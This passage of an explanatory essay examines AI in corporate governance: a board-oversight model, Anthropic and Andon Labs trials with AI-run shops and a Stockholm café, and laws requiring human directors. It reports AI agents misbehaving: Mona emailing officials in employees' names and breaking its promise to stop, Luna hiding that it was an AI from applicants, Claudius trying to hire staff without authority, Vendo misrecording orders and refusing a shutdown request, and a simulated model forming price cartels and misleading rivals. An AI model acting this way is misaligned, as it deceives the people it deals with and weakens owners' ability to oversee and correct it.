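(1 − η)*w* + (1 − π)*B* ≥ κ*w* + *B*

The limit on π falls to (1 − η − κ)*w*/*B*, so shareholders need a more lenient board to keep the chief executive talking. Because her job is safer, they also pay her a smaller bonus, which lowers the limit further. In Ferreira and Li's graphed example, where η is 0.4 and κ is 0.2, the chance that the board is tough is 50% without AI and about 28% with it. The company is worth less because it keeps more weak chief executives. Chief executives are no better off, because lower pay cancels out the greater security.

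In this model, the chief executive still goes to the board when she fails. The damage occurs because she could have asked the machine instead.

AI can also make her better at assessing deals herself. She then fails less often and the company is worth more, but oversight still weakens. Shareholders can motivate her with a smaller bonus, which gives her less reason to risk her job by asking for help. If AI raises her own ability by half in the same example, the chance of a tough board drops to about 23%.

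Oversight improves when AI makes directors much better advisers, because the chief executive then gains more by consulting them, and shareholders can appoint a tougher board that the chief executive will still consult. But the directors' lead over AI as advisers has to grow substantially. If AI gets better and that lead stays the same, oversight still declines.

In the model, giving directors an AI system that can discover the chief executive's failures without her help changes nothing, because shareholders have already arranged her pay and the board so that she always admits them. This result is harder to believe, since real chief executives sometimes hide things however well their contracts are written. A board dealing with one of them would presumably welcome such a system.

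The conclusion also depends on a limit to severance pay. If a company could pay a dismissed chief executive any amount, it could often have both a tough board and honest reports, because losing the job would no longer hurt her. Ferreira and Li defend the limit by pointing to American tax rules, which in effect cap severance at three times base salary. The cap makes the model more realistic, but part of the problem then comes from a rule that legislators could change.

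There is little direct evidence so far. Ferreira and Li cite a large survey in which top executives' use of AI rose by more than 50% in 2025, and chief executives used it more often than their colleagues. They also cite experiments in which people with access to AI advice largely stopped saying "I don't know" and got fewer answers right. This fits the worry that boards won't hear about problems, but the cause is different, because the people in the experiments overestimated what they knew, while the chief executive in the model knows she has failed.

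The assumption that the board gives better advice than AI is the one most likely to go out of date. If that stops being true, the chief executive has no reason to consult the directors, and they can no longer judge how capable she is from her requests for advice. They could still dismiss her, but would find it harder to know when they should.

### Purpose, blame and trust

BCG's scenario of an AI-only firm goes much further, opening with a new insurer that charges half the usual premiums and settles claims in minutes. No such firm exists, and BCG does not know whether one will appear in five years or fifteen. It expects the first in fields such as software, algorithmic trading and digital marketing, where little of the work is physical. BCG wrote the scenario for executives who might want advice on competing with such a firm, which gives it a reason to make the scenario alarming.

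According to BCG, one advantage of an AI chief executive is that it could change the whole firm at once, with "zero resistance" from the agents below it. But the firm would also lose people like Amazon's warehouse managers, who could object to an order, so bad orders would take effect just as smoothly.

BCG expects even this firm to have human founders who set its mission, sign its documents and take on the legal duty to act in its interest. When people list work that machines cannot take over, they usually name these tasks and winning trust.

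The argument about purpose rests on a distinction between prediction and judgment, which Möslein takes from the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb. A machine can predict how much a company would save by closing a plant. But judging whether the saving is worth the lost jobs and the damage to the company's reputation requires knowing what matters most to the organisation, and the economists thought machines would be unable to make such judgments for the foreseeable future.

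A founder who owns the whole company and pays attention can set the machine's goals fairly well without a human chief executive, by telling it what they care about. But any statement of purpose short enough to write down leaves most of the hard choices open. A company told to make money and treat its workers decently still has to decide what to do with an ageing factory, and a machine that makes this choice is deciding part of the company's purpose. If a company has thousands of shareholders, they may also want different things and rely on the board to settle the matter.

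The law keeps directors careful partly by threatening them with personal losses and partly by paying them for success. Möslein doubts that either would work on a machine that owns nothing and wants no money. The Cambridge researchers add that deleting an AI system doesn't undo the harm it has caused. Möslein suggests checking a machine's code before appointing it, which he thinks would make its obedience to the rules easier to predict than a person's. That may be true of a program that follows written rules, but the behaviour of today's large language models comes from training, so nobody can vet them simply by reading their code.

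Insurance could cover the losses a machine causes, so punishing the machine may be unnecessary as far as money goes. Many companies already insure their human directors against claims, so a director who makes an expensive mistake often doesn't pay for it personally. An insurer would also have good reason to demand safeguards and to charge more for a reckless system. But paying a claim does not remove whoever made the mistake, and it gives the owners a reason to be careful only if they bear part of the cost through higher premiums or uninsured losses. Insurers also need some record of past failures to set a sensible price, and an entirely new kind of chief executive has none.

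Trust may be easier to replace than it seems. BCG cites a study in which 89% of executives said that meeting in person seals deals, and an AI-only company has no one to send. But BCG also suggests that established firms could lend their names to such companies, for example by guaranteeing that a new insurer will honour its policies. Customers would then trust the guarantor, much as people trust a bank without knowing who runs it. A guarantor with its own money at risk might insist on a say in how the insurer behaves. If it only collected a fee and sent someone to shake hands, that person might have had no part in setting the deal's terms.

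## What happened when AI systems were given businesses to run

Much of the public evidence about AI agents running real businesses comes from one small start-up, Andon Labs in San Francisco, which tests the safety of AI systems. Since 2025 it has put agents in charge of vending machines, a shop and a café. Unlike the boardroom games, these trials involved real money and real customers, some of whom tried to cheat.

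| Trial | AI model | When | Result | What people still did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | About a month in spring 2025 | Lost money | Restocked the fridge and played the wholesaler |
| Project Vend, second phase | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | Later in 2025 | Few loss-making weeks by the end | Approved purchases, restocked and undid bad deals |
| Andon Market, San Francisco | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | From April 2026 | $40,000 of its $100,000 gone by September | Served customers, employed the staff and reviewed a dismissal |
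| Andon Café, Stockholm | Google's Gemini | From April 2026 | Still unprofitable in November | Made the coffee and dealt with official registrations |

### A snack shop in Anthropic's office

In spring 2025 Anthropic let one of its Claude models run a shop in its San Francisco office. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the company told the model to make a profit by stocking popular products and warned it that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

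The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Andon Labs' employees restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. They also acted as the wholesaler, though nobody told Claudius this.

Claudius was good at finding suppliers. When a customer asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two. It also refused orders for harmful goods. But it was much worse at making money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which cost $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 beside a staff fridge where the same drink was free. The shop lost the most on metal cubes, which became a craze among the staff. Claudius bought them in quantity and sold them for less than it had paid.

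Claudius also failed to learn from its mistakes. An employee asked why it gave Anthropic's staff a 25% discount when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. Once it invented a conversation with a non-existent employee of Andon Labs, and the next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic never found out exactly what caused this episode.

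Anthropic said it would not hire Claudius, but thought better tools and models could fix most of the failures. It also pointed out that an AI manager doesn't have to be perfect for companies to adopt it, as long as it can match people in some jobs at a lower cost.

### An AI chief executive

For the second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models and gave Claudius customer records, a web browser and a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. Claudius still needed a person to pay suppliers for every purchase. The business expanded to New York and London, and by the end it rarely had a loss-making week, according to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025).

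One of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to look up the price and delivery time of a new product before quoting them. Prices rose and waits got longer, but the quotes were more realistic. Anthropic compared this requirement to the procedures and checklists that stop employees from repeating mistakes.

Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash. It set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and ruled on requests to treat customers leniently. After it started, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items.

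But Seymour Cash, which refused more than a hundred requests for leniency, approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the business the full price of a sale, where a discount would have cost only part of it. Anthropic concluded that the business may have started to make money despite its chief executive.

Both agents ran on the same model, so they had many of the same weaknesses. Anthropic suspects that the main one came from training the model to be helpful, which made it act like a friend who wants to be nice. Adding a manager with the same weakness did little to correct it. Some nights the two agents sent each other messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning instead of running the business.

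Seymour Cash also briefly lost its job as chief executive when Claudius mistook a vote on a name for an election. Anthropic's staff were voting on what to call the new chief executive, and one of them, Mihir, suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague told Claudius that their entire part of the organisation had voted for this name, and Claudius accepted this without evidence. The colleague then proposed "Big Mihir" instead. Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected as the actual chief executive, and the people overseeing the project had to restore Seymour Cash.

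Claudius confused a vote on a name with a vote on who should be in charge, and it accepted one person's word for how others had voted. This mattered little in a snack shop, but it would be serious in a larger company. An agent that made the same mistakes when counting shareholders' votes could hand control of the company to whoever lied most confidently. The overseers could correct the mistakes only because they noticed them and because their authority did not depend on Claudius.

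The agents were also unclear about what they were allowed to do. Claudius had no authority to employ anyone, but when someone reported shoplifting, it tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until a staff member told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

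It is hard to tell how much of the better performance came from better agents, because the customers had also changed. Anthropic's staff had grown tired of pressing Claudius for deals. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), reporters at *The Wall Street Journal*, who were new to bargaining with an AI, talked their machine into giving away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt. The sums were also tiny. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), its seven vending machines had taken in a little over $14,000 in total, using six models and serving more than 500 people.

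### Profits in simulation

Andon Labs also tests models on Vending-Bench, a simulation in which they run a vending machine business. By the time Andon Labs moved on to shops, it found the simulated results so convincing that it saw no need to repeat the trials with real machines. Blockworks' *The theory and practice of AI companies* quotes the company as saying that running vending machines had become "too easy for them".

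Lukas Petersson, who co-founded Andon Labs, was just as confident about the real machine in Anthropic's office. In June 2026 he said he did not think people could do much better (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). But another of his agents, Vendo, had just had trouble buying supplies for the *Fortune* conference where he was speaking. About 25 of the magazine's journalists had sent it requests, many of them at the same time. It lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they were not. It then ordered everything the night before, and the goods arrived just in time.

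Petersson said that such agents do well with a single task but get overwhelmed by a hundred at once. If so, a high score in a simulation is a fair guide to how an agent would restock one machine, but a poor guide to how it would cope with a crowd of people who interrupt, change their minds and lie. The score also doesn't measure whether customers will want what the agent decides to sell.

Some models behaved ruthlessly in the simulations. One paid its competitors to leave a market and then raised its prices. Another, Claude Opus 4.6, formed price cartels, misled competitors about suppliers, and sold KitKats at a 75% markup to a rival called Owen that urgently needed stock. In other cases, the models bought together to get bulk discounts.

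Such tactics may well be profitable in a simulation. If the most ruthless models also earn the most, owners will be tempted to choose them, even though ruthlessness may not have produced the profit. A more capable model might be better at both finding cheap suppliers and spotting a desperate rival, and it could have made most of its money through the suppliers. Cartel profits would also be smaller if the simulation included fines, lawsuits and trading partners who refused to deal with a cheat again. The greater risk is that an owner who tells an agent only to make money will not learn how it did so until somebody complains.

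### Andon Market

Andon Labs' next trial was a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. The company signed a three-year lease and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card, internet access and instructions to open a store and make a profit, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. The shop, Andon Market, opened in April 2026.

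Luna could handle each of these tasks, but often did so oddly. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on sale. When it tried to hire a painter for the shopfront, it picked one in Afghanistan. The day after the opening, it lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask if someone could come in. None of the stock had a price tag. It included two boxes of an imitation Connect Four game, four copies of a book about mushrooms and many candles, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026).

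Only Luna could approve a sale, which also caused trouble. Customers pay by picking up a telephone and telling Luna what they want. In June two visitors from the Boston hospital Beth Israel Deaconess tried to buy two mugs while Luna was offline, but the clerk, unlike an ordinary shop assistant, was not authorised to take their money. The visitors spent about two weeks exchanging emails with Luna, and the mugs arrived broken.

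Reports of the shop's losses differ mainly because they date from different months. Bloomberg early on reported a loss of about $13,000, according to *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, bzh.life's Ukrainian summary of its reporting. Slashdot quotes an SFGate report that the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000 by September. Sales didn't come close to covering even the cost of tokens, the units of text AI companies charge for.

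The shop may have lost even more than $40,000. Bzh.life puts the rent at $7,500 a month, or $37,500 for five months. If Luna also had to pay two full-time workers and buy stock and tokens from its budget, it should have had much less than $60,000 left. Andon Labs is probably paying some of these bills separately, in which case the shop has lost more than its balance suggests. Luna's estimate that it needed to take in about $500 a day to break even also looks too low, since that would leave only about $7,500 a month after rent for everything else.

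The losses are weak evidence about how well Luna runs a shop. Many new shops lose money in their first months, and nobody gave a person the same lease and budget for comparison. Luna predicted a profit within three months, but the founders thought this unlikely from the start, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. They also plan to replace the model whenever a better one comes out, so if the shop becomes profitable, it will be hard to tell how much of the improvement came from what Luna had learned and how much from the newer model. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) calls the place part store and part social experiment, and it could succeed as an experiment even if it sells little.

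It is also less clear than it seems who runs the shop from day to day. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, says Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input. These include orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards. Luna asks "the Board" when it lacks a tool or is unsure about strategy, which gives it about the same authority as many human shop managers.

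Felix, one of the clerks, described the job differently to *IEEE Spectrum*, which Slashdot also quotes. He said he almost felt that he ran the shop himself, alongside an AI with a checklist. He sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check things in the back room because nobody would be left to watch the shop. Luna sees the shop through cameras and photographs, and has repeatedly asked him to remove what it takes to be a loose coaster, which Felix can see is an electrical cover in the floor. As Aghion and Tirole would predict, some of the real authority has passed from the AI to its subordinate, who has better information.

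### A worker late for 17 shifts

In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna had fired an employee who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. SFGate reported that the employee also left their post during shifts and charged snacks to the store's card. Luna had a smaller part in the decision than the press suggested when it reported this as the first time an AI manager had fired a person.

Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Luna gave the employee warnings and arranged extra training, but did nothing more. Eventually Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna then recommended ending the person's employment, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

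Those people had decided that the matter needed attention, which rule was relevant and when Luna should consider it. By then Luna was most likely to recommend dismissal. The Next Web claims more broadly that every important decision has followed a human prompt. This is true of the dismissal but hard to reconcile with its own account of Luna choosing the stock and hiring the staff. In the dismissal, people raised the question and the software made the recommendation, which is almost the reverse of a chief executive signing whatever the software proposes.

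Petersson said a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner, and he rejected the idea that the AI had been more ruthless. He was partly right. Luna was gentler than Claude Opus 4.6 had been with Owen, although the two are different models in very different settings. But Luna was lenient partly because it forgot things. Workers can't rely on that kind of leniency, because the same manager could just as easily forget that it had promised someone a day off.

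Felix called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility when employees needed time off, but Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reported that other workers described having an AI manager as "nauseating and disgusting". *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (Barmann, April 2026) reported that Luna was paying women less than men. The shop has so few employees that two people's wages could create this gap. It is therefore not good evidence of a general bias, but a woman paid less would still want to know who could correct her pay.

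For now, Andon Labs is the legal employer of everyone who works in the shop. It guarantees their pay and says that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. If Luna, the AI running the shop, cancels a shift, people at the company sort out the worker's pay. Petersson said the company would also step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision. These protections are sensible, but with them in place the trial cannot show how staff would fare if the owner simply did what the software recommended.

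Luna's hiring was less reassuring than the dismissal. Luna offered some applicants a job after a single phone call of five to 15 minutes, and did not always tell them that it was an AI. It explained that mentioning this in a job advertisement might "deter good applicants before they even read the role". When one applicant apologised for not being able to see Luna's face because the camera was off, Luna admitted that it was an AI and had no face. Many applicants would want to know that they would be working for an AI.

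### A café in Stockholm

In mid-April 2026, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm managed by an AI agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. Human baristas make and serve the coffee, while Mona handles almost everything else, according to PBS. Mona's instructions were to run a profitable café, be friendly and work out the details for itself.

Mona set up electricity and internet, advertised for staff, opened accounts with wholesalers and got a permit for outdoor seating, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). Mona could not use BankID, the digital identification on which much Swedish business depends, so it managed some of these tasks by avoiding anything that required it. It signed a three-year electricity contract without comparing prices because that supplier did not require BankID, according to a Croatian report, tportal's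 *Kafićem u Stockholmu upravlja AI*. People had to help with tasks where BankID was unavoidable, such as tax filings.

Running the café day to day was harder than opening it. Mona bought 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. Some days it ordered too much bread, and other days it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It bought 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. Andon Labs told this story in its own post, which *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes. The baristas displayed Mona's strangest purchases on a shelf in view of customers and called it the Hall of Shame.

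Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the repeat orders on Mona's limited context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Once an old order no longer fits, Mona can't take it into account when placing new ones. Developers may solve this technical problem with longer windows or better records. But the limited window does not explain the eggs. Mona could order food but did not check whether the kitchen could cook it, and a perfect record of previous egg orders would not have helped.

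Mona also emailed government offices in the names of Andon Labs' employees while applying for a licence to sell alcohol. It reasoned that officials would take a request more seriously if it came from a real person. When its overseers objected, it promised to stop, but soon sent another message in a different employee's name. This is more worrying than the napkins because Mona, like Luna when it was hiring, hid that it was an AI when being open about it got in the way of its task. Both agents were generally friendly to the people they dealt with, yet still misled some of them.

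By May the café had sold more than $5,700 of food and drink, but had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000. Much of the money had gone on setting up, so this was not yet a sign of failure. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café took in. At $10 a sale, ten sales would bring in $100 a day, about half what the café averaged in its first weeks.

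A café with fewer than ten sales a day could not afford a human manager either, and can hardly afford its baristas. Mona's tokens might be a small expense in a busy café, so this case does not show that AI managers cost too much. It is more damaging that few people in Stockholm wanted to buy coffee there after more than six months, though the reports do not establish whether that was because of Mona, the location or the end of the novelty.

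### The people who can step in

Petersson told the *Fortune* conference that Andon Labs' businesses operate without any human decision-maker. But he and his colleagues decided to open them, chose the models, wrote the instructions and put up the money, and they can change any of these things at any time. Like most people who own a chain of shops, they don't have the time or the wish to approve each order of greeting cards.

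He expects top executives to survive automation but few of the people under them, leaving a future chief operating officer without many colleagues. If he is right, a person could hold the top post in a company where nobody else could explain a decision or object to one. At Andon Market and the café, the baristas who complained about the eggs, the clerk who ignored a bad order and the staff who remembered the attendance policy all did this work. An owner who dismissed them to save money would also lose most of the people likely to notice when the machine was wrong.

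The power to step in also depends on the agent accepting it. Before the conference, one of *Fortune*'s journalists asked Vendo to shut itself down and hand control back to a human, and it refused. It was probably right to refuse a stranger with no authority over it, since otherwise any customer could close the business. But Claudius had accepted a stranger's version of an election, so agents cannot always tell who has authority over them. An owner needs an agent that refuses such an order from customers but obeys it from the owner, and preferably a way to switch the agent off without its agreement.

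Andon Labs has a commercial interest in how people read these results. In September 2026 it announced Pion, a platform that lets other people hand a business over to its agents, with access to email, telephones and banking. For now, Pion is a research preview with a waiting list. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) says Andon Market has no clear purpose beyond marketing the company behind it. That is a little harsh, because Andon Labs has publicised many failures that a pure marketing exercise would have left out, but embarrassing stories attract attention too. Petersson's estimate that AI could replace the people at a company like Walmart in about two years is a guess, and Petersson has a product to sell.

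Pion could produce more useful evidence than another shop, because the owners would be risking their own money in ordinary businesses. They might also be less careful than Andon Labs about guaranteeing wages and reviewing dismissals.

As of July 2026, Skyfall AI was still only planning to install an AI chief executive at a small software or e-commerce company. This would be a better test in some ways. The company would already have customers and accounts, so anyone could compare its results before and after the change, and it would not need people to do physical work such as brewing coffee. But Skyfall's target of doubling revenue within six months is a poor one because it doesn't require a profit. Claudius could have doubled its revenue much faster by selling more metal cubes at a loss.

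## Why company law requires people at the top

Skyfall AI can call its software a chief executive because companies are largely free to give out titles as they choose. They have much less freedom in choosing directors. The United States, Britain, India and Germany all require at least one human on the board, and in most cases every director must be human.

Lawyers call a human being a natural person. A company is a legal person, which means it can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. Software is neither. The rule that a company director must be a human being, called a natural-person requirement, would keep software off the board even if a legislature made it a legal person.

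### The rule in four countries

The Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* requires every member of a corporation's board to be "a natural person". The rules on officers, such as the chief executive, contain no such phrase, and leave officers' titles and duties to the company's bylaws or board. A Delaware company might therefore be able to make an AI system its chief executive. But the same rules provide for an officer's death and resignation, so their drafters presumably had human beings in mind.

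Britain is less strict: section 155 of the *Companies Act 2006* requires at least one director to be human. The others can be companies, according to the Act's official explanatory note. In 2015 Parliament approved a tougher rule that would require every director to be human unless ministers made an exception. By August 2026 the government had brought it into force only for limited purposes.

Section 149 of India's Companies Act 2013, which appears in the Income Tax Department's *Company to have Board of Directors* (2013), requires a company's board to consist of "individuals". At least one of them must spend 182 days of the financial year in India, a requirement that is hard to apply to software that may be running in several countries at once. German stock companies have a supervisory board, which appoints the managers, and a management board, which runs the company. Only a natural person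 with full legal capacity may join the management board.

These rules do not test ability. In Britain, a 16-year-old can be a private company's only director, but a global accounting firm cannot, because it is not a human being. A machine would be excluded for the same reason, even if it ran companies better than anyone alive.

### Someone to question, fine or bar

A 16-year-old director can owe duties and suffer for breaking them. Directors must make decisions with reasonable attention and skill (the duty of care) and put the company's interests before their own (the duty of loyalty). British courts judge care by what a reasonably diligent person in the same job would have done, and they expect more of a director with special expertise. Loyalty includes refusing gifts from people who want something from the company. If a director's brother owns a building the company wants to rent, the director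 must tell the other directors before the company signs the lease.

German managers who break their duties must compensate the company themselves, and each of them is liable for the whole loss. If anyone disputes whether they were careful, they have to prove that they were. Insurance can weaken such rules, so German legislators limited it. When a company buys insurance for a manager, the manager must still pay at least 10% of the damage, up to a cap that can't be lower than one and a half times their fixed annual pay. A manager with fixed pay of €1 million who causes a loss of €5 million would have to pay at least €500,000.

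Besides imposing financial penalties, the law can bar people from running companies. British courts can disqualify people from being directors, and any appointment of a disqualified person is void. Germany bars people convicted of certain insolvency offences and frauds from management boards for five years. It is hard to see how a court would do the same to software, because the developer could release a new version the next day and a judge would have to decide whether it was still the software that had been banned.

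The lawyer Jenil Jain goes further in Bar and Bench's *Can Indian company law accommodate AI directors?*, arguing that directors' duties presuppose a mind. Acting in good faith, for example, requires actual honesty. For many crimes, an Indian court convicts a company by attributing to it the intentions of the people who direct it. If software directed the company, the court would find no intentions to attribute. On this view, replacing a human director with an AI system would remove a person who could be held responsible.

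Jain's argument works better for crime than for carelessness, because a judge could compare a machine's decision with what a reasonably diligent director would have done, without asking what the machine believed. Companies don't have minds either, yet Britain lets them serve as directors. Jain points out that India's courts have recognised Hindu deities as legal persons, but a deity acts through a human manager who answers for what is done in its name.

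The Delaware Code's *§ 351 Management by stockholders* (2020) lets a small "close corporation" have its stockholders manage it instead of a board, but those stockholders then take on all the liabilities of directors. Liability therefore moves with the power to decide, and a legislature that wanted AI directors could keep to this principle by making a named person liable for each one, though that person would want a say in what the AI did.

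Courts are also lenient with directors, for reasons that depend on a human having made the decision. Under the business judgment rule, judges do not second-guess a decision that turned out badly if the directors informed themselves and honestly thought it was good for the company. Business requires risks, and judges are not obviously better than directors at choosing which ones to take. Montagnani and Passador (2026) argue in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0* that this leniency makes sense only while AI informs directors' judgment, and that if AI replaces their judgment, the rule protects "abdication".

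Montagnani and Passador would keep the rule and add no new duties. They expect courts to look for signs that directors understood and supervised the systems they relied on. The European Union's AI Act doesn't regulate boards directly, but it pushes companies toward such supervision by requiring human oversight and records for high-risk systems. Montagnani and Passador fear that companies will respond with paperwork, which can record approval of every step without showing that anyone thought about it.

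### Four machines with impressive titles

Deep Knowledge Ventures treated a program called Vital as a board observer. Vital scored biotechnology investments for risk on about 50 measures and had no vote. It could not legally have been a director, because Hong Kong law requires a director to be a person or, in some private companies, another company.

Vital may still have had some influence. According to Bar and Bench, the managing partner said the firm would not invest without the program's approval. If the partners kept to this, Vital could veto investments although it had no vote, but they could drop their promise whenever they liked. By 2019 the firm no longer used Vital.

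A decade after Vital, International Holding Company in Abu Dhabi gave a similar place to a system called Aiden Insight. The system was openly a non-voting observer, so the human directors kept all the votes and liability. Jain would like India to recognise such observers officially and hold a named human director accountable for each one. This seems sensible, provided the named director can also stop the board from using the system.

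In August 2022 NetDragon, a Chinese online games company, announced that a "virtual" employee called Tang Yu would be rotating chief executive of its main subsidiary. The company said the system would supply data and analysis for daily decisions and help manage risk. These tasks were closer to those of a planning department, though the title suggested that Tang Yu was at the top of the chain of delegation. Any authority it had came from the people who had appointed it, and they could take it back.

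SKAI, the system at Kazakhstan's national wealth fund, has the strongest claim of the four because its promoters gave it a vote. The vote's legal force is doubtful because Kazakhstan's general law on joint-stock companies reserves board seats for natural persons. SKAI would need a special provision, perhaps in the separate legislation that governs the fund. The state, which owns the fund, could enact one.

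Suppose SKAI's vote did count and tipped the board towards a disastrous investment. The human directors who voted the same way could still be made to explain themselves, but they could fairly point out that the investment would not have passed without the vote of a member whom nobody can sue.

### Companies with no people in them

An owner who wants an AI system in charge of a company could try to hide it inside a second company and make that one a director of the first. In *The (partial) replacement of human directors by AI-systems*, Veys describes this scheme in Belgium, where it fails because the law requires any company serving as a director to name a human as its permanent representative. In Britain, the AI system's company could join the board directly, but only if the board also had a human director.

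American law has a more promising gap, because a limited liability company, or LLC, needs no board. It has members, who usually own it, and an operating agreement, which is their contract on how to run it. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in a series of articles from 2014 that these rules let software control an LLC. In his scheme, a founder sets up an LLC, writes an operating agreement that commits it to do whatever a certain program decides, and then resigns as its only member. The program is still not a legal person, but it now controls the LLC, which is one and can own a house or hire a lawyer.

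An LLC is supposed to have members, and under the uniform act on which many states base their law, it must dissolve if it has none for 90 days in a row. Bayern thought careful drafting could get around this. In one of his versions, two LLCs each become the other's only member, so neither is ever without a member.

Critics such as the lawyer Matthew Scherer replied that Bayern had read the statutes too literally. They argued that legislators wrote the statutes for people who wanted to do business together, and that a judge would probably disregard an arrangement in which two companies had no owners but each other, or dissolve both companies. Both sides are predicting what a judge would do, and the critics' prediction seems more likely, at least when a company is sued by someone it harmed. A memberless company that paid its bills might go unnoticed for years because nobody would have a reason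 to sue it.

Lynn LoPucki was more worried than either. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) he argued that existing law allows software to control companies, and that American states are unlikely to stop it because they compete for incorporation fees and a stricter state would lose business. He expected software-controlled companies to do best in crime and terrorism, because there would be nobody to imprison.

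LoPucki may have underestimated how many outsiders a company needs. It needs a bank, which usually has to find out who owns or controls the company, and a supplier of computing power. A court can give orders to both. Cryptocurrency weakens this safeguard because a program can hold it without a bank, but most landlords still want ordinary money.

Decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, are the nearest thing to a real test of this requirement. In a DAO, people who hold digital tokens vote on proposals, and code on a blockchain carries out many of their decisions. Some founders hoped that an organisation with no office, directors or registration would be out of regulators' reach.

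The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives in the United States, sued Ooki DAO, a decentralized autonomous organization, in 2022 for running an illegal trading platform. In 2023 a federal court in California ruled that Ooki DAO counted as a "person" that the commission could sue, fined it about $640,000 and ordered its website taken down. The court heard only the commission's side, because nobody appeared to defend Ooki DAO.

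In 2024 another federal judge in California considered a lawsuit against Lido DAO by an investor who had lost money on its tokens. The judge let the case proceed on the basis that Lido could be a general partnership, in which partners are personally liable for the business's debts. The judge also allowed claims against three large investment firms that had allegedly helped to run Lido. Those firms might have been better protected from liability if Lido had been an ordinary company with a board.

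These cases only partly support Bayern's critics. Ooki and Lido had human token holders, some of them rich, and the courts looked for them. If software had owned every token, the judges might have found nobody worth suing except the people who wrote the code, and they could have sold it or died by then.

### Relaxing the rule or tightening it

In *Beyond Human Oversight*, Daeenabi (2025) argues that American corporations should be free to choose AI directors, alongside human directors and organisations, a change that would be simple to draft. Daeenabi argues that AI directors could help companies in ways that human directors cannot, that the usual defences of requiring directors to be natural persons fail, and that Americans generally leave businesses free to arrange their own affairs.

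The appeal to freedom is persuasive for shareholders, who can vote against putting a machine on the board or sell their shares if they dislike the idea. But the people who live beside the company's chemical plant have not agreed to anything, and they may one day need someone to sue. It is also unclear how much a company would gain. Its board can already ask a machine for advice on every agenda item, so the reform would mainly give the machine a vote.

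Daeenabi's proposal would be easier to accept if someone were answerable for the AI director. Veys recommends compulsory insurance to compensate victims and a human representative whom a court could question. Together, these measures would in effect restore much of the requirement that directors be natural persons.

Several American states have moved in the other direction by denying legal personhood to AI, along with such things as animals and rivers. Idaho passed such a law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. These laws stop software from owning a company's assets in its own name, but they do little to stop it from running the company, because the company is already a legal person and can own the assets itself.

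Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would bar AI systems from serving as a company's officers, directors or managers. It would also hold people, such as the systems' owners and users, responsible for the harm the systems cause. A law like this would close the gap that Delaware leaves open for chief executives, but it would still allow a human chief executive to do whatever the software recommends.

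California's legislators have started lower in the company, with workers managed by software. In 2025 they passed the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October as too broad. The 2026 version has the same central aim of preventing employers from letting AI alone decide to fire someone.

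Andon Labs did roughly what such a rule would require when its staff reviewed Luna's recommendation to dismiss the employee who had been late. But they had only one case to consider and knew that journalists were watching. A manager with 200 recommendations to review in a morning could satisfy the same rule by approving them all without reading them, so a good law would also have to let the worker challenge the result.

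The companies that build the most advanced AI systems have accepted some human oversight, at least on paper. On 29 September 2026, the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord with Donald Trump. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026).

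A board committee gives the public someone to question when a system causes damage, and an auditor may uncover things that executives would rather keep from the board. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that ignores it mainly risks embarrassment and the president's anger, whereas a director who ignores the *Companies Act* can end up in court.

### A name on the register

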